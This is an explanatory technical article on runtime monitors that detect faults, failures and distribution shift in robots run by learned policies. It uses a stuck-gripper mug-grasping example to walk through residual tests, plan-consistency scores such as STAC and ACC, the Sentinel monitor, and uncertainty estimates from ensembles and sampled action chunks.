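# Detecting faults and distribution shift in robots and other embodied AI systems with consistency and uncertainty signals

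## What a fault monitor in a robot watches for

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's controller, reads the robot's sensors and commands, and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Control engineers have built monitors for industrial machinery since the 1970s, mostly by comparing a machine's behavior with equations that describe it. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns observations into actions, and nobody wrote down what that network should do when a finger jams or a camera shifts. A monitor for these robots therefore needs another definition of normal, which usually comes from recordings of the robot doing its task well.

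Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that most robots in use today are still single-purpose industrial machines, and that the more versatile ones remain unreliable. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A monitor does not improve the policy, but it can shorten the time between a mistake and someone stopping the arm.

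### The control loop and a stuck gripper

A policy works in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors produce an observation, the policy uses it to compute an action (such as a target hand position and gripper width), the motors carry out the action, and the sensors record the changed scene. A rollout is one complete, recorded attempt at a task. Most current policies for handling objects learn by imitation. People demonstrate the task, and training adjusts the network until its actions resemble theirs. The most capable are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the mug" and output robot actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, judges that VLAs still "fall well short of human-level reliability", because changes in lighting, an object's pose or the wording of an instruction can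 disrupt them.

Policies of this type usually generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk before the policy receives a new image. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that leading systems run this way for as long as 0.5 to 1 second, during which the policy cannot respond to anything. They attribute this practice mainly to the policies' short memory. Human demonstrators draw on what happened earlier, but most policies receive only the last one or two frames. When the researchers gave policies a long enough history, performance was best in those that received new images most often.

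Suppose an arm has 120 steps, at ten steps per second, to pick up a mug. Its policy generates 16 actions at a time, and the arm carries out eight of them before the policy receives the next image. The hand reaches the mug and the fingers begin to close. At step 40, just after the policy receives an image, the gripper motor sticks with the fingers half shut. The policy keeps commanding a tighter grip, but the fingers don't move. The next image arrives at step 48. In the demonstrations, the arm always lifted after the fingers closed, so around step 60 it rises without the mug, and the empty hand moves over the table until the rollout ends. A monitor that reads the finger position at every step could detect the fault at step 41, while one that reads only the policy's images could detect it at step 48 at the earliest.

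### Fault, failure, shift and anomaly

The stuck motor is a fault, which is a defect in a sensor, motor, program or model. The mug left on the table is a failure, because the robot did not complete the task as required. Here the fault led to the failure, but often one occurs without the other. If the same motor had stuck at step 90, with the fingers already tight around the mug, the grip would have held and the rollout would have succeeded. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place errors between faults and failures. An error is a wrong state somewhere in the system. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never show up outside the system as a failure.

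The meaning of "failure" differs between fields. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves the word for a permanent interruption of a system's ability to perform its function. Dropping a mug doesn't meet that definition, since the arm can try again, but robot-learning researchers nearly always use "failure" for this kind of event.

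A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it now operates in. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. An anomaly is a single unusual observation or event, such as a person's sleeve passing in front of the camera, and it can occur without a shift in the overall conditions. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when test and training conditions match exactly.

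So a robot can fail even in a familiar scene. Its grasp may slip even when the mug, table and light are the ones in the demonstrations. (The definition allows the policy's poor grip to be called a fault in the model, but testers who count faults mostly count the ones they caused themselves.) Conversely, a shift may do no harm, depending on what changes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of a simulated scene at a time. New table and background textures lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, only from 97.1 to 92.4 percent, while moving the camera lowered it to 59.7. The newer policy π0.5 shows the same pattern, with success rates in *ΔWAM* (2026) of 96.9 percent normally, 94.6 with a new background and 75.4 with a moved camera. For the policy introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a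 new background lowers the success rate by 1.1 points and a new camera pose lowers it by 78.8.

A new tablecloth is not always safe. The original OpenVLA fell from 76.5 to 25.3 percent under the same change of textures. On a real arm, *ΔWAM* reports that replacing the tabletop background cut π0.5's average progress on moving ingredients from 0.73 to 0.10, though with only three trials per condition. How much a shift affects performance depends on the policy, so a monitor can't predict the effect by measuring only how different the scene looks.

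### Why a robot is harder to monitor than an image classifier

A policy helps to produce its own future inputs, whereas an image classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next. For this reason, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) argue in *OOD-RL-Bench* that methods built for classifiers do not carry over directly to policies. In the stuck gripper example, the room did not change, but the arm rose with an empty hand, which produced images that the demonstrations hardly contain.

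Small errors can build up in the same way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε at each step in situations that the demonstrator also visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. This is because one slip may lead to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where further slips become likely. With T = 120 and ε = 0.001, a policy would make 0.12 mistakes per rollout on average if its errors had no consequences, but could make as many as 14.4 in the worst case. A policy that can recover from a slip does far better than this worst case. For continuous actions such as motor commands, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

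A monitor's alarm threshold has to be right for whole rollouts, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector raises a false alarm on one normal image in 1,000, and the 120 steps of a rollout were independent, about 11 percent of good rollouts would contain at least one false alarm. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in runs and the true share could be quite different. Errors also differ in their consequences. Sinha and colleagues compare a drone that misses a distant bird of an unknown breed with one that misses a nearby tree. And a robot cannot simply withhold its answer as a classifier can, because even standing still is an action.

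### Signals of trouble

The oldest signal comes from a consistency check, which tests whether two things that should agree do. In the example, the commanded finger width keeps shrinking while the measured width doesn't change. The gap between what a model predicts and what a sensor measures is called a residual, and it is central to fault detection in control engineering. *Diagnostic et commande a tolerance de fautes 1* (2019) traces this line of work to Beard in 1971 and Jones in 1973. A learned policy gives a monitor more pairs to compare. For example, successive action chunks overlap in time, so the monitor can check whether the plan made at step 48 still matches the one made at step 40. Agreement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though, since a policy can consistently follow a bad plan.

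A monitor can also estimate the policy's uncertainty by drawing several action chunks for the same image, or querying several separately trained networks, and measuring how much the outputs differ. They may differ because the policy lacks knowledge or training data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no demonstration included a mug without a handle, more demonstrations would help. The outputs may also differ because of real variety or noise, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. If demonstrators sometimes took the mug by the handle and sometimes by the rim, a good policy should produce both grasps, however many demonstrations are added. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the policy faces a situation it hasn't learned to handle, but a raw measure of spread mixes the two. A small spread can also be misleading, because a network can give nearly identical outputs that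 are all wrong.

A monitor can also ignore the policy's outputs and score how unfamiliar the situation is. It measures the distance from the training data to the current image or, more often, to the network's embedding of the image (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network). An empty hand above an untouched mug should score high, but a harmless new tablecloth may too, and a slip in a familiar scene may barely raise the score. This is a form of novelty detection. Mittag and colleagues trace parts of it to Parzen's 1962 work on estimating probability densities, and to neural networks that Sakurada and Yairi trained in 2014 to reconstruct normal data, so that a poor reconstruction marks an unusual input.

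### From score to threshold to alarm

The monitor reduces any signal to an anomaly score, a number computed at each step that is higher when there is more evidence of trouble. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Failures are rare and too varied to collect examples of all of them in advance, so a common procedure sets the threshold using only successes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) computes the score over successful rollouts set aside for this purpose, then places the threshold so that only a small chosen share of them would have crossed it. With twenty successful mug rollouts, for example, setting the threshold at the second-highest peak score means that one of them, or 5 percent, would have raised an alarm. Under stated assumptions, conformal prediction turns this sort of calibration into a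 guaranteed limit on false alarms.

A monitor can also add up its score over many steps. Agia and colleagues sum the disagreement between successive chunks over the whole rollout, so a slight but persistent jitter eventually crosses the threshold. Page's cumulative-sum procedure of 1954, a statistical method for detecting change in a stream of measurements, similarly adds up deviations from a reference value and signals when the total grows too large. It suits lasting changes, such as a motor that stays stuck, better than a single odd frame.

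### Scoring a detector on ten rollouts

Ten invented rollouts of the mug task can illustrate the standard measures. Each rollout has a peak anomaly score, and the alarm threshold is 0.60.

| Rollout | What happened | Fault | Task | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper motor sticks at step 40 | yes | failed | 0.90 |
| 2 | Camera image freezes, hand closes beside the mug | yes | failed | 0.80 |
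| 3 | Gripper motor loses force, mug drops | yes | failed | 0.70 |
| 4 | Familiar scene, grasp slips | no | failed | 0.40 |
| 5 | Gripper motor sticks after a firm grasp | yes | succeeded | 0.75 |
| 6 | Dim light | no | succeeded | 0.50 |
| 7 | New tablecloth | no | succeeded | 0.40 |
| 8 | Nothing unusual | no | succeeded | 0.30 |
| 9 | Nothing unusual | no | succeeded | 0.20 |
| 10 | Nothing unusual | no | succeeded | 0.10 |

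The true-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm in rollouts 1, 2 and 3 but not in rollout 4, so the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm. Only rollout 5 has one, so the rate is 1/6, or 0.17. The true-negative rate is the remaining 5/6, or 0.83. Agia and colleagues count an alarm at any step of a failed rollout as a true positive, so an alarm at step 5 of rollout 1 would count even though the motor was still working then.

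Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, here (0.75 + 0.83)/2 = 0.79. It is useful because a detector cannot score well by never raising an alarm. Such a detector would be right on six of these ten rollouts, and on 95 of 100 if the robot failed only five times, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in both cases, the same as guessing.

All of these figures change with the threshold. At 0.35 the detector catches all four failures but also raises alarms on three of the six successes, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.75. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a failure, scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats ties the same way. Four failures and six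 successes make 24 pairs. Rollouts 1 and 2 outscore all six successes, and rollout 3 outscores five. Rollout 4 outscores three and ties with a fourth, the tablecloth rollout. The total is 20.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.85.

Labeling the same table by fault instead of failure makes rollouts 1, 2, 3 and 5 the positives. All four score above the 0.60 threshold and every other rollout scores below it, so balanced accuracy and AUROC both rise to 1.0 with the scores and threshold unchanged. The detector's one false alarm under the failure labels was a real fault that did no harm, and its one miss was a failure without a fault. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures fault detection or failure detection.

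## Checking that predictions, plans and sensors agree

A consistency check needs a measure of how much the two quantities it compares normally differ. Engineers can often calculate this for a machine with known equations, but for a robot that runs a learned policy they mostly have to estimate it from recordings.

### Predicted and measured position

Suppose a motion model predicts where the robot's hand will be a tenth of a second from now, and a camera then measures where it is. The two positions differ by 3 cm in one direction and 1 cm in the other. In normal operation, these differences, called residuals, are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of 1 cm in each direction. The classical test divides each squared residual by its expected variance and adds the results, which gives 3²/1² + 1²/1² = 10.

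If normal errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each direction. A healthy system's score then exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2), so a limit of −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99 gives false alarms on 5 percent of steps. The score of 10 is above this limit and raises an alarm. Without a fault, only 0.7 percent of steps would score that high.

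The US Air Force Academy (USAFA ECE) course page *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* gives the general form of the score as D² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of residuals and S is their expected covariance. S describes how large the errors usually are and how they vary together. If errors in the two directions usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.8, the same residuals would score 14.4, because one large error and one small one would be an unusual combination.

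The test works because a fault enlarges the residual but not S. In a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for combining a motion model with measurements, S comes from the filter's assumptions about motion and sensor noise, which don't include the fault. But the filter keeps using the faulty measurements to update its estimate. According to USAFA ECE, the estimated position can drift from the true one while the filter's stated uncertainty stays small.

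Faults that grow slowly take time to detect. In one of the course exercises, the error in a satellite distance measurement grows by 3 meters per second, and the normal standard deviation is 5 meters. With an alarm limit of 8.83, the score crosses the limit after about 5 seconds, and about 0.3 percent of normal measurements cause false alarms. Lowering the limit to 4 shortens the delay to 3.3 seconds but raises the false alarm rate to about 4.6 percent.

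Even the 5 percent limit in the first example is much too low for a robot that runs the test at every step. It would produce an average of six false alarms per good rollout of the 120-step mug task. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a rollout below 5 percent, a tester can divide the 5 percent by 120. This raises the limit to 15.6, so the score of 10 no longer triggers an alarm.

Adding up scores over a window restores some sensitivity to lasting faults. USAFA ECE's course demonstration *Fault Detection* pairs this running sum with the single-measurement test, which catches large faults at once but detects slow drifts poorly. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the limit for a sum of 30 one-direction scores is 43.8, or 1.46 per score, while the limit for a single score is 3.84. A constant bias of 0.7 standard deviations therefore raises the average sum to its limit, but it takes a bias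 of 1.7 to raise the average single score to its limit.

Robot builders can keep this form of test but replace the textbook threshold with a measured one. *OA-WAM* (2026) describes a policy that also forecasts where objects will be. Its monitor divides the squared gap between an object's forecast and detected positions by the variance of that gap. The researchers estimated the normal size of the gap from 100 fault-free rollouts and set the threshold on 400 others. They did this separately for each predictor and each source of depth measurements because their errors differ in size.

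### Learning the prediction from recordings

Equations can predict where an arm will move, but it is much harder to write equations for how a mug tips or a cloth folds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a learned model, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which consists of five neural networks. Each network takes the robot's current state and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. All five learn from recordings of the policy running, but each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random resample of the data.

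At each step, the monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in total. It compares all of them with the state that the sensors then measure. The anomaly score is the smallest squared error:

score = min over m and k of ‖s − ŝ(m, k)‖²

where s is the measured next state and ŝ(m, k) is sample k from network m.

Suppose the stuck gripper in the mug task jams with its fingers 4 cm apart, while the mug's handle is 1.5 cm thick. The policy commands the fingers to close further. For simplicity, this example uses only three samples, which predict that the next width will be 3.4, 3.5 and 3.7 cm. A working gripper reaches 3.6 cm, so the smallest squared error is 0.01 cm². The stuck gripper stays at 4.0 cm, so the smallest squared error is 0.09 cm², nine times as large. The monitor can compute this error at step 41. If the fingers had stuck at exactly 1.5 cm, their width would not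 reveal the fault, because the fingers also stop there in good rollouts.

Haider and colleagues use the smallest error among the predictions because one correct prediction is enough to call a step normal. When the hand pushes a mug, the mug may slide or tip, and a good model predicts both. Averaging the errors would penalize the model for predicting the outcome that did not occur. In theory, with enough samples, one would be close to any outcome, including an abnormal one, but the researchers did not see this with 200 samples per network. They also tried using the spread of the predictions as a score, but it did worse, probably because the networks often make the same confident mistake.

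Because PEDM takes the action into account, it can detect a fault that the policy compensates for. If a motor weakens and the policy corrects by pushing harder, the arm may stay in familiar positions, but each push moves it less than the model predicts. A score based only on the arm's position would miss the fault.

PEDM needs a compact and complete description of the state, such as joint angles and speeds. Most robots that handle objects rely on cameras, and Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, describe predictions of future images as computationally demanding and noisy. Some newer monitors predict a compressed representation of the scene instead. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which tests the action chunk that a policy has committed to against a separately trained predictor. The predictor's parameters stay fixed during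 the rollout, so the standard of comparison doesn't change.

A learned model's normal error also varies within a task. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this error typically rises late in a rollout and near contacts, even when nothing is wrong. In the mug task, the fingers touch the handle shortly after step 40, so normal error would be high around the time the motor sticks. A single threshold for all steps has to be above that peak, which makes the monitor less sensitive at other steps.

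One remedy is to divide each error by the standard deviation that the model predicts, as *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does, so that errors count for less where the model is unsure. But a learned model's predicted deviation depends on its input, so it may grow just when a fault puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation. The division would then shrink the error and make the fault harder to detect, a risk that the classical test doesn't have.

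A simpler score can also detect disturbances better than a more complex one. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared scores on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The test used 700 normal movement sequences and 5,250 artificially disturbed ones. Plain prediction error reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.972 for a version scaled by spread and 0.957 for the maximum of several different signals. The monitors received only the positions of the pusher and the goal, so the result may not carry over to tasks where contact makes normal errors uneven.

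### Comparing one sensor with another

A wheeled robot can estimate how far it has moved from its wheel rotation and, separately, from the shift in its camera image. Say the wheels give 50 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the camera gives 42 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 1² + 2² = 5. The monitor's score is the squared difference divided by this variance, or 8²/5 = 12.8. Only 1 percent of scores would exceed 6.63 in normal operation, so the monitor raises an alarm.

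The alarm does not identify which sensor is wrong, and perhaps neither is. If the wheels spin on a wet floor, the wheel sensor measures their rotation correctly, but the assumption that rotation equals movement no longer holds.

With enough sensors, a monitor can look for the faulty one. USAFA ECE describes a bank of filters for satellite navigation, each of which leaves out one satellite. When one satellite's data is wrong, only the filter that excludes it stays consistent. A robot with wheels, a camera and a laser scanner could similarly compute three estimates, each leaving out one sensor. If two sensors fail together, the filters must leave out pairs, and enough good sensors must remain to check the result.

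The two measurements can also come from different kinds of sensors. An arm's joint angles and the known lengths of its links determine where its hand is, and the camera should show the hand in the same place. If someone bumps the camera, the two positions will differ from then on. In tests by Fei and colleagues, moving the camera cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than a third. This check would detect that change, but it wouldn't flag a new tablecloth, which changes neither position.

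Using a model in place of a second sensor is called analytical redundancy. According to *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection* (2023), it depends on accurate models or expert knowledge and can struggle with unforeseen faults. If the noise is not Gaussian, the chi-square limit also gives the wrong rate of false alarms. *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* (2025) addresses this problem for vehicles that combine a laser scanner with motion sensors. It models the noise as a mixture of several Gaussians and works out how that mixture affects the residual before applying a chi-square test.

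A cross-sensor check would miss the stuck gripper because the finger sensor and the camera both correctly show the fingers 4 cm apart. The check would help if the finger sensor froze while the fingers kept moving.

### Comparing successive plans

In the mug task, the plan from step 40 covers steps 40 to 55, and the plan from step 48 covers steps 48 to 63, so both contain actions for steps 48 to 55. Agia and colleagues compare these overlapping parts with a method called statistical temporal action consistency (STAC). They reason that a policy that plans ahead implicitly predicts how the scene will change. If the prediction is right, the plan should change little when the policy receives the next image.

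The policies they studied start from random noise and can produce a different action chunk each time for the same image. STAC therefore compares two distributions of plans. It samples many chunks at each of the two steps, 256 for tasks with several good solutions and 32 for the others, and computes a statistical distance between the two sets. One such distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

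Here a and a′ are the overlapping parts of chunks from the earlier step, b and b′ are the overlapping parts of chunks from the later step, and E is the average over samples. The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) is 1 for identical plans and falls toward 0 as they differ more, and β sets how quickly it falls. The distance is large when plans within each set resemble one another more than they resemble plans in the other set.

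These distances are never negative, so STAC's running total never falls, and a rollout that crosses the threshold also ends above it. Agia and colleagues prove that if the threshold is based on the final totals of the calibration rollouts and conditions stay the same, the chance of a false alarm in a new successful rollout is at most a chosen value. The proof does not cover successful rollouts under distribution shift or guarantee that STAC will catch failures.

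The running total also has a drawback because it tends to be higher in longer rollouts, and a failed rollout may continue to the time limit while a successful one stops early. Li and colleagues examine how much of detectors' measured performance comes from these differences in length.

On PushT, STAC caught fewer failures when the robot replanned more often. With chunks of 16 actions, it caught 95 percent of failures when the robot carried out eight actions before replanning, 78 percent with four and 61 percent with two. Agia and colleagues explain that little changes in two steps, so even a failing policy's consecutive plans look alike. A policy that responds more quickly to new images may therefore be harder to monitor this way.

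### A cheaper comparison

Sampling dozens of chunks is cheap for a small policy but slow for a VLA with billions of parameters. Seligmann and colleagues found that STAC with 32 samples could not keep up with their two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, even on a fast graphics card. Their alternative, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares only the one chunk that the policy generated at each step:

ACC = (1/3) Σ (1/v) × mean |p − q|

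The sum runs over the three coordinates of the hand's position. For each coordinate, p is the earlier plan, q is the later plan, and the mean covers the steps where they overlap. The divisor v is the range of positions in the overlapping part of the later plan, with a minimum value so that a nearly motionless robot does not get a huge score. Dividing by v makes the same error count for more during slow, precise work. A mismatch of 2 cm in one coordinate adds 0.07 if the hand is due to move 10 cm in that direction, but 0.27 if it is due to move only 2.5 cm.

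A policy may change its plan once for a good reason, so the monitor smooths the score. Each smoothed score is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.1 times the current ACC. Seligmann and colleagues found such strong smoothing necessary, but it means that a constant disagreement takes seven chunks to reach half its full effect on the score. In the mug task, a disagreement that began at step 48 would reach that point at step 96, with only 24 steps left.

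The comparison covered six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each policy and task. Methods were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every failure scores higher than every success. ACC did better than STAC in nine of the twelve combinations of task and policy, sometimes by a wide margin (1.00 to 0.30 with X-VLA on a kitchen task). On the simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks, STAC did slightly better with X-VLA, averaging 1.00 to ACC's 0.96, but ACC did better with π0.5, averaging 0.75 to STAC's 0.45. Since the better method can depend on the policy, it would be unwise to choose one without trying both on the policy in question.

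The full monitor, which combines ACC with a score for unfamiliar situations, added 3 milliseconds to the 136 that X-VLA takes to produce a chunk. *ActProbe* (2026) uses a signal that also takes little compute, the mean squared error between the overlapping parts of two chunks. All these methods need chunks that overlap, so they cannot monitor a policy that generates one action at a time, such as the original OpenVLA, or a robot that carries out every chunk to the end.

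ACC and STAC are also poorly suited to detecting the stuck gripper. ACC uses only the planned hand position, and Agia and colleagues leave open-or-close gripper commands out of STAC because they are hard to include in a measure of distance between plans. Either method could therefore detect the fault only if the arm's plan changed. The plans may start to disagree if the image of half-open fingers makes the policy pause or try again, but if the policy still plans to lift at step 60, the plans agree and the score stays low.

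### When a task can be done in two ways

A plan can also change when nothing is wrong. Suppose the demonstrators took the mug by the handle on its left about half the time and by the rim on its right the other half, and simplify each plan to one number, −1 for the handle and +1 for the rim. With β = 1, STAC's distance takes the values below. The last column shows the gap between a single plan drawn at step 40 and a single plan drawn at step 48, which ACC is based on.

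| What the policy does | STAC distance | Gap between single plans |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both options open at both steps | 0 | 0 or 2, by chance |
| Commits to the grasp it has begun | 0.49 | 0 |
| Switches from a definite handle grasp to a definite rim grasp | 1.96 | 2 |

Both methods react strongly to the switch, which may leave the hand hovering between handle and rim, but their false alarms have different causes. Comparing single plans can raise a false alarm when both options are still possible and the policy happens to sample one and then the other. STAC can raise one when the policy settles on one option, because the distribution of plans narrows even though the hand continues as planned.

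The experiments don't settle which problem is worse. Agia and colleagues tried a simpler method that measures the gap between the plan the robot was following and the closest of the newly sampled plans. In a task where two robot arms close a box, this method raised false alarms in 73 percent of successful rollouts with box sizes outside the training data, compared with 7 percent for STAC. Seligmann and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that ACC avoids false alarms while a policy is choosing between plans, because it ignores plans the robot never followed. But on Cups, the real-world task for which their demonstrations contained several ways of acting, ACC and STAC scored almost the same (0.97 and 0.98 with X-VLA, 0.60 and 0.61 with π0.5). ACC's better results on other tasks may come more from its smoothing and its adjustment for speed.

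The successful rollouts used to calibrate either method should include every acceptable way of doing the task. If all twenty calibration rollouts use the handle, the threshold may be too low for rollouts in which the policy first has to choose how to do the task.

### Sentinel and the policy that is consistently wrong

Agia and colleagues designed STAC as one half of a monitor called Sentinel. The other half is a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that answers questions about images. It receives a video of the rollout so far, at about one frame per second, along with the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. Sentinel prompts it to write and answer questions about the movements of the robot and the objects, judge whether the robot can still finish in time, and conclude with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either half does.

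The researchers tested Sentinel on simulated robots and on a real one that pushes a chair under a table. They calibrated STAC on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the real task, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile. To cause failures, they changed the sizes or positions of objects beyond the range in the demonstrations. Each cell in the results table gives the percentage of failures caught, followed by the percentage of successes with a false alarm.

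| Task and main type of failure | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box, erratic | 99 / 6 | 77 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Close a box, consistently wrong | 65 / 3 | 88 / 11 | 96 / 14 |
| Cover an object with a cloth, consistently wrong | 12 / 7 | 85 / 7 | 88 / 11 |
| Push a real chair | 80 / 10 | 90 / 0 | 100 / 10 |

Across the two sets of failures in which the policy was consistently wrong, STAC caught 44 percent and Sentinel caught 93 percent. STAC did poorly because it measures whether the policy changes its plan, and these policies mostly did not. In the cloth task, the policy tended to release the cloth before reaching the object. Each new plan agreed with the last one, so the distances between plans stayed as small as in a good rollout. More samples or a lower threshold would hardly help, because the distances show no sign of the failure. ACC has the same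 weakness. Seligmann and colleagues note that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

The 44 percent figure combines two very different results, 12 and 65 percent, so it depends on the mix of tasks. The researchers also assigned each failure the type that its scene change mainly produced, so some rollouts in the "consistently wrong" sets may have been erratic. That could be one reason STAC caught so many on the box task.

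Adding the vision-language model lowered accuracy on erratic box failures from 96 percent of rollouts with STAC alone to 91 percent with Sentinel, because the second detector added more false alarms than correct detections. The real-robot test had only ten failures and ten successes, so each rollout accounts for 10 percentage points in the table.

The best model depended on the task. GPT-4o worked well on the box task but raised false alarms in 95 percent of successful cloth rollouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised false alarms in most successful box rollouts but was the best of three models on the cloth task, where the researchers also took a majority vote over three versions of the instructions. Sentinel's results use the better model for each task, and a user would need some labeled rollouts to make that choice. Agia and colleagues expected models newer than these 2024 ones to do better and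 differ less.

The vision-language model's alarms also came late, on average 21 to 22 seconds into box rollouts with a 24-second limit, and after 12 of 13 seconds in the cloth task. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a robot that makes no progress but isn't behaving erratically rarely needs to be stopped at once. The delay would be too long for the mug task. A video would show the empty hand rising above the mug by about step 70, which is the kind of evidence STAC lacks, but GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, and the whole rollout lasts 12 seconds.

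## Measuring how uncertain the robot's policy is

A policy that outputs continuous actions gives hand positions and gripper widths, but no indication of how reliable they are. Some older VLAs write each action as a series of tokens, as a language model writes words, and a monitor can read the probability of each token. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that many recent VLAs have no such probabilities, because they compute an action directly or turn random noise into an action chunk. A model that can write text may output a confidence estimate in words, but a monitor that has only the actions usually estimates uncertainty by changing something that should make little difference, such as the random noise or the network's weights, and measuring how much the actions change.

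### Disagreement between separately trained policies

The standard approach is to train several policies on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting weights or with the data in a different order. Such a group is called an ensemble. If M policies receive the same image and policy m outputs position a(m), their disagreement is the variance

variance = (1/M) Σ (a(m) − ā)²

where ā is the mean of the M positions. For an action chunk, the monitor averages this variance over all coordinates and future steps. Suppose three policies send the hand to 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 cm to reach a familiar mug. The variance is 0.007 cm². For a mug without a handle, which no demonstration included, they output 9, 12 and 15 cm, and the variance is 6 cm².

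Training pushes every policy in an ensemble toward the demonstrated actions, so the policies agree where demonstrations are plentiful. Where demonstrations are scarce, many functions fit the data equally well, and the random starting weights and data order influence which one a policy learns. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) caution in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that ensemble members often learn similar functions anyway, so they may agree even where they have no data.

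If each policy also produces varied actions of its own, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each policy + variance of the policies' mean actions

The first part is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Suppose a mug has one good grasp 10 cm to the left and another 10 cm to the right. If two policies each split their samples evenly between the grasps, the total variance is 100 cm², all of it within the policies. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the total is still 100 cm², but all of it is between the policies. The epistemic part doesn't capture differences between policies that have the same mean. For example, if one policy uses both grasps equally and the other always reaches for the empty space halfway between them, both means are 0, so the epistemic part is zero.

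An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run a policy, and the space needed to store it. Keller and colleagues needed about four hours on one GPU to prepare a second copy of SmolVLA, a small VLA with 550 million parameters, and another 35 minutes each time they updated it with new demonstrations. Larger VLAs would take much longer.

### Sampling one policy many times

A monitor can instead sample many action chunks from one policy for the same image, each from different random noise. This needs no second model, but it measures only the variation within that policy. It also doesn't work for a policy such as OpenVLA-OFT, which always gives the same chunk for the same input.

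Variance is a poor summary of these samples when a task has several good solutions. Suppose one policy's ten sampled hand positions divide evenly between the two grasps at −10 and +10 cm. Their variance is 100 cm². Another policy's ten samples lie at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 cm, as if it had no definite target, and their variance is only 8.25 cm². By this measure the first policy is about twelve times as uncertain, although all its samples are good grasps.

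Entropy depends on how many different places the samples occupy and how evenly they fill them, not on how far apart those places are. If the monitor divides the range into cells 1 cm wide, and p(c) is the share of samples in cell c, then

entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The two grasps fill two cells equally, which gives 1 bit (0.69 nats). The spread-out samples fill ten cells equally, which gives 3.32 bits (2.30 nats). The policy without a definite target now has the higher score.

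Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use this idea in action-chunk entropy (ACE), one of the two scores in their monitor FIPER. ACE samples a batch of chunks. For each future step, it sorts the predicted hand positions into three-dimensional cells and computes their entropy, then adds up the entropies for all steps in the chunk. Computing entropy over whole chunks at once would need far too many samples, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the chunk's length. The researchers used batches of 256 chunks for two tasks and 30 or 32 for three others.

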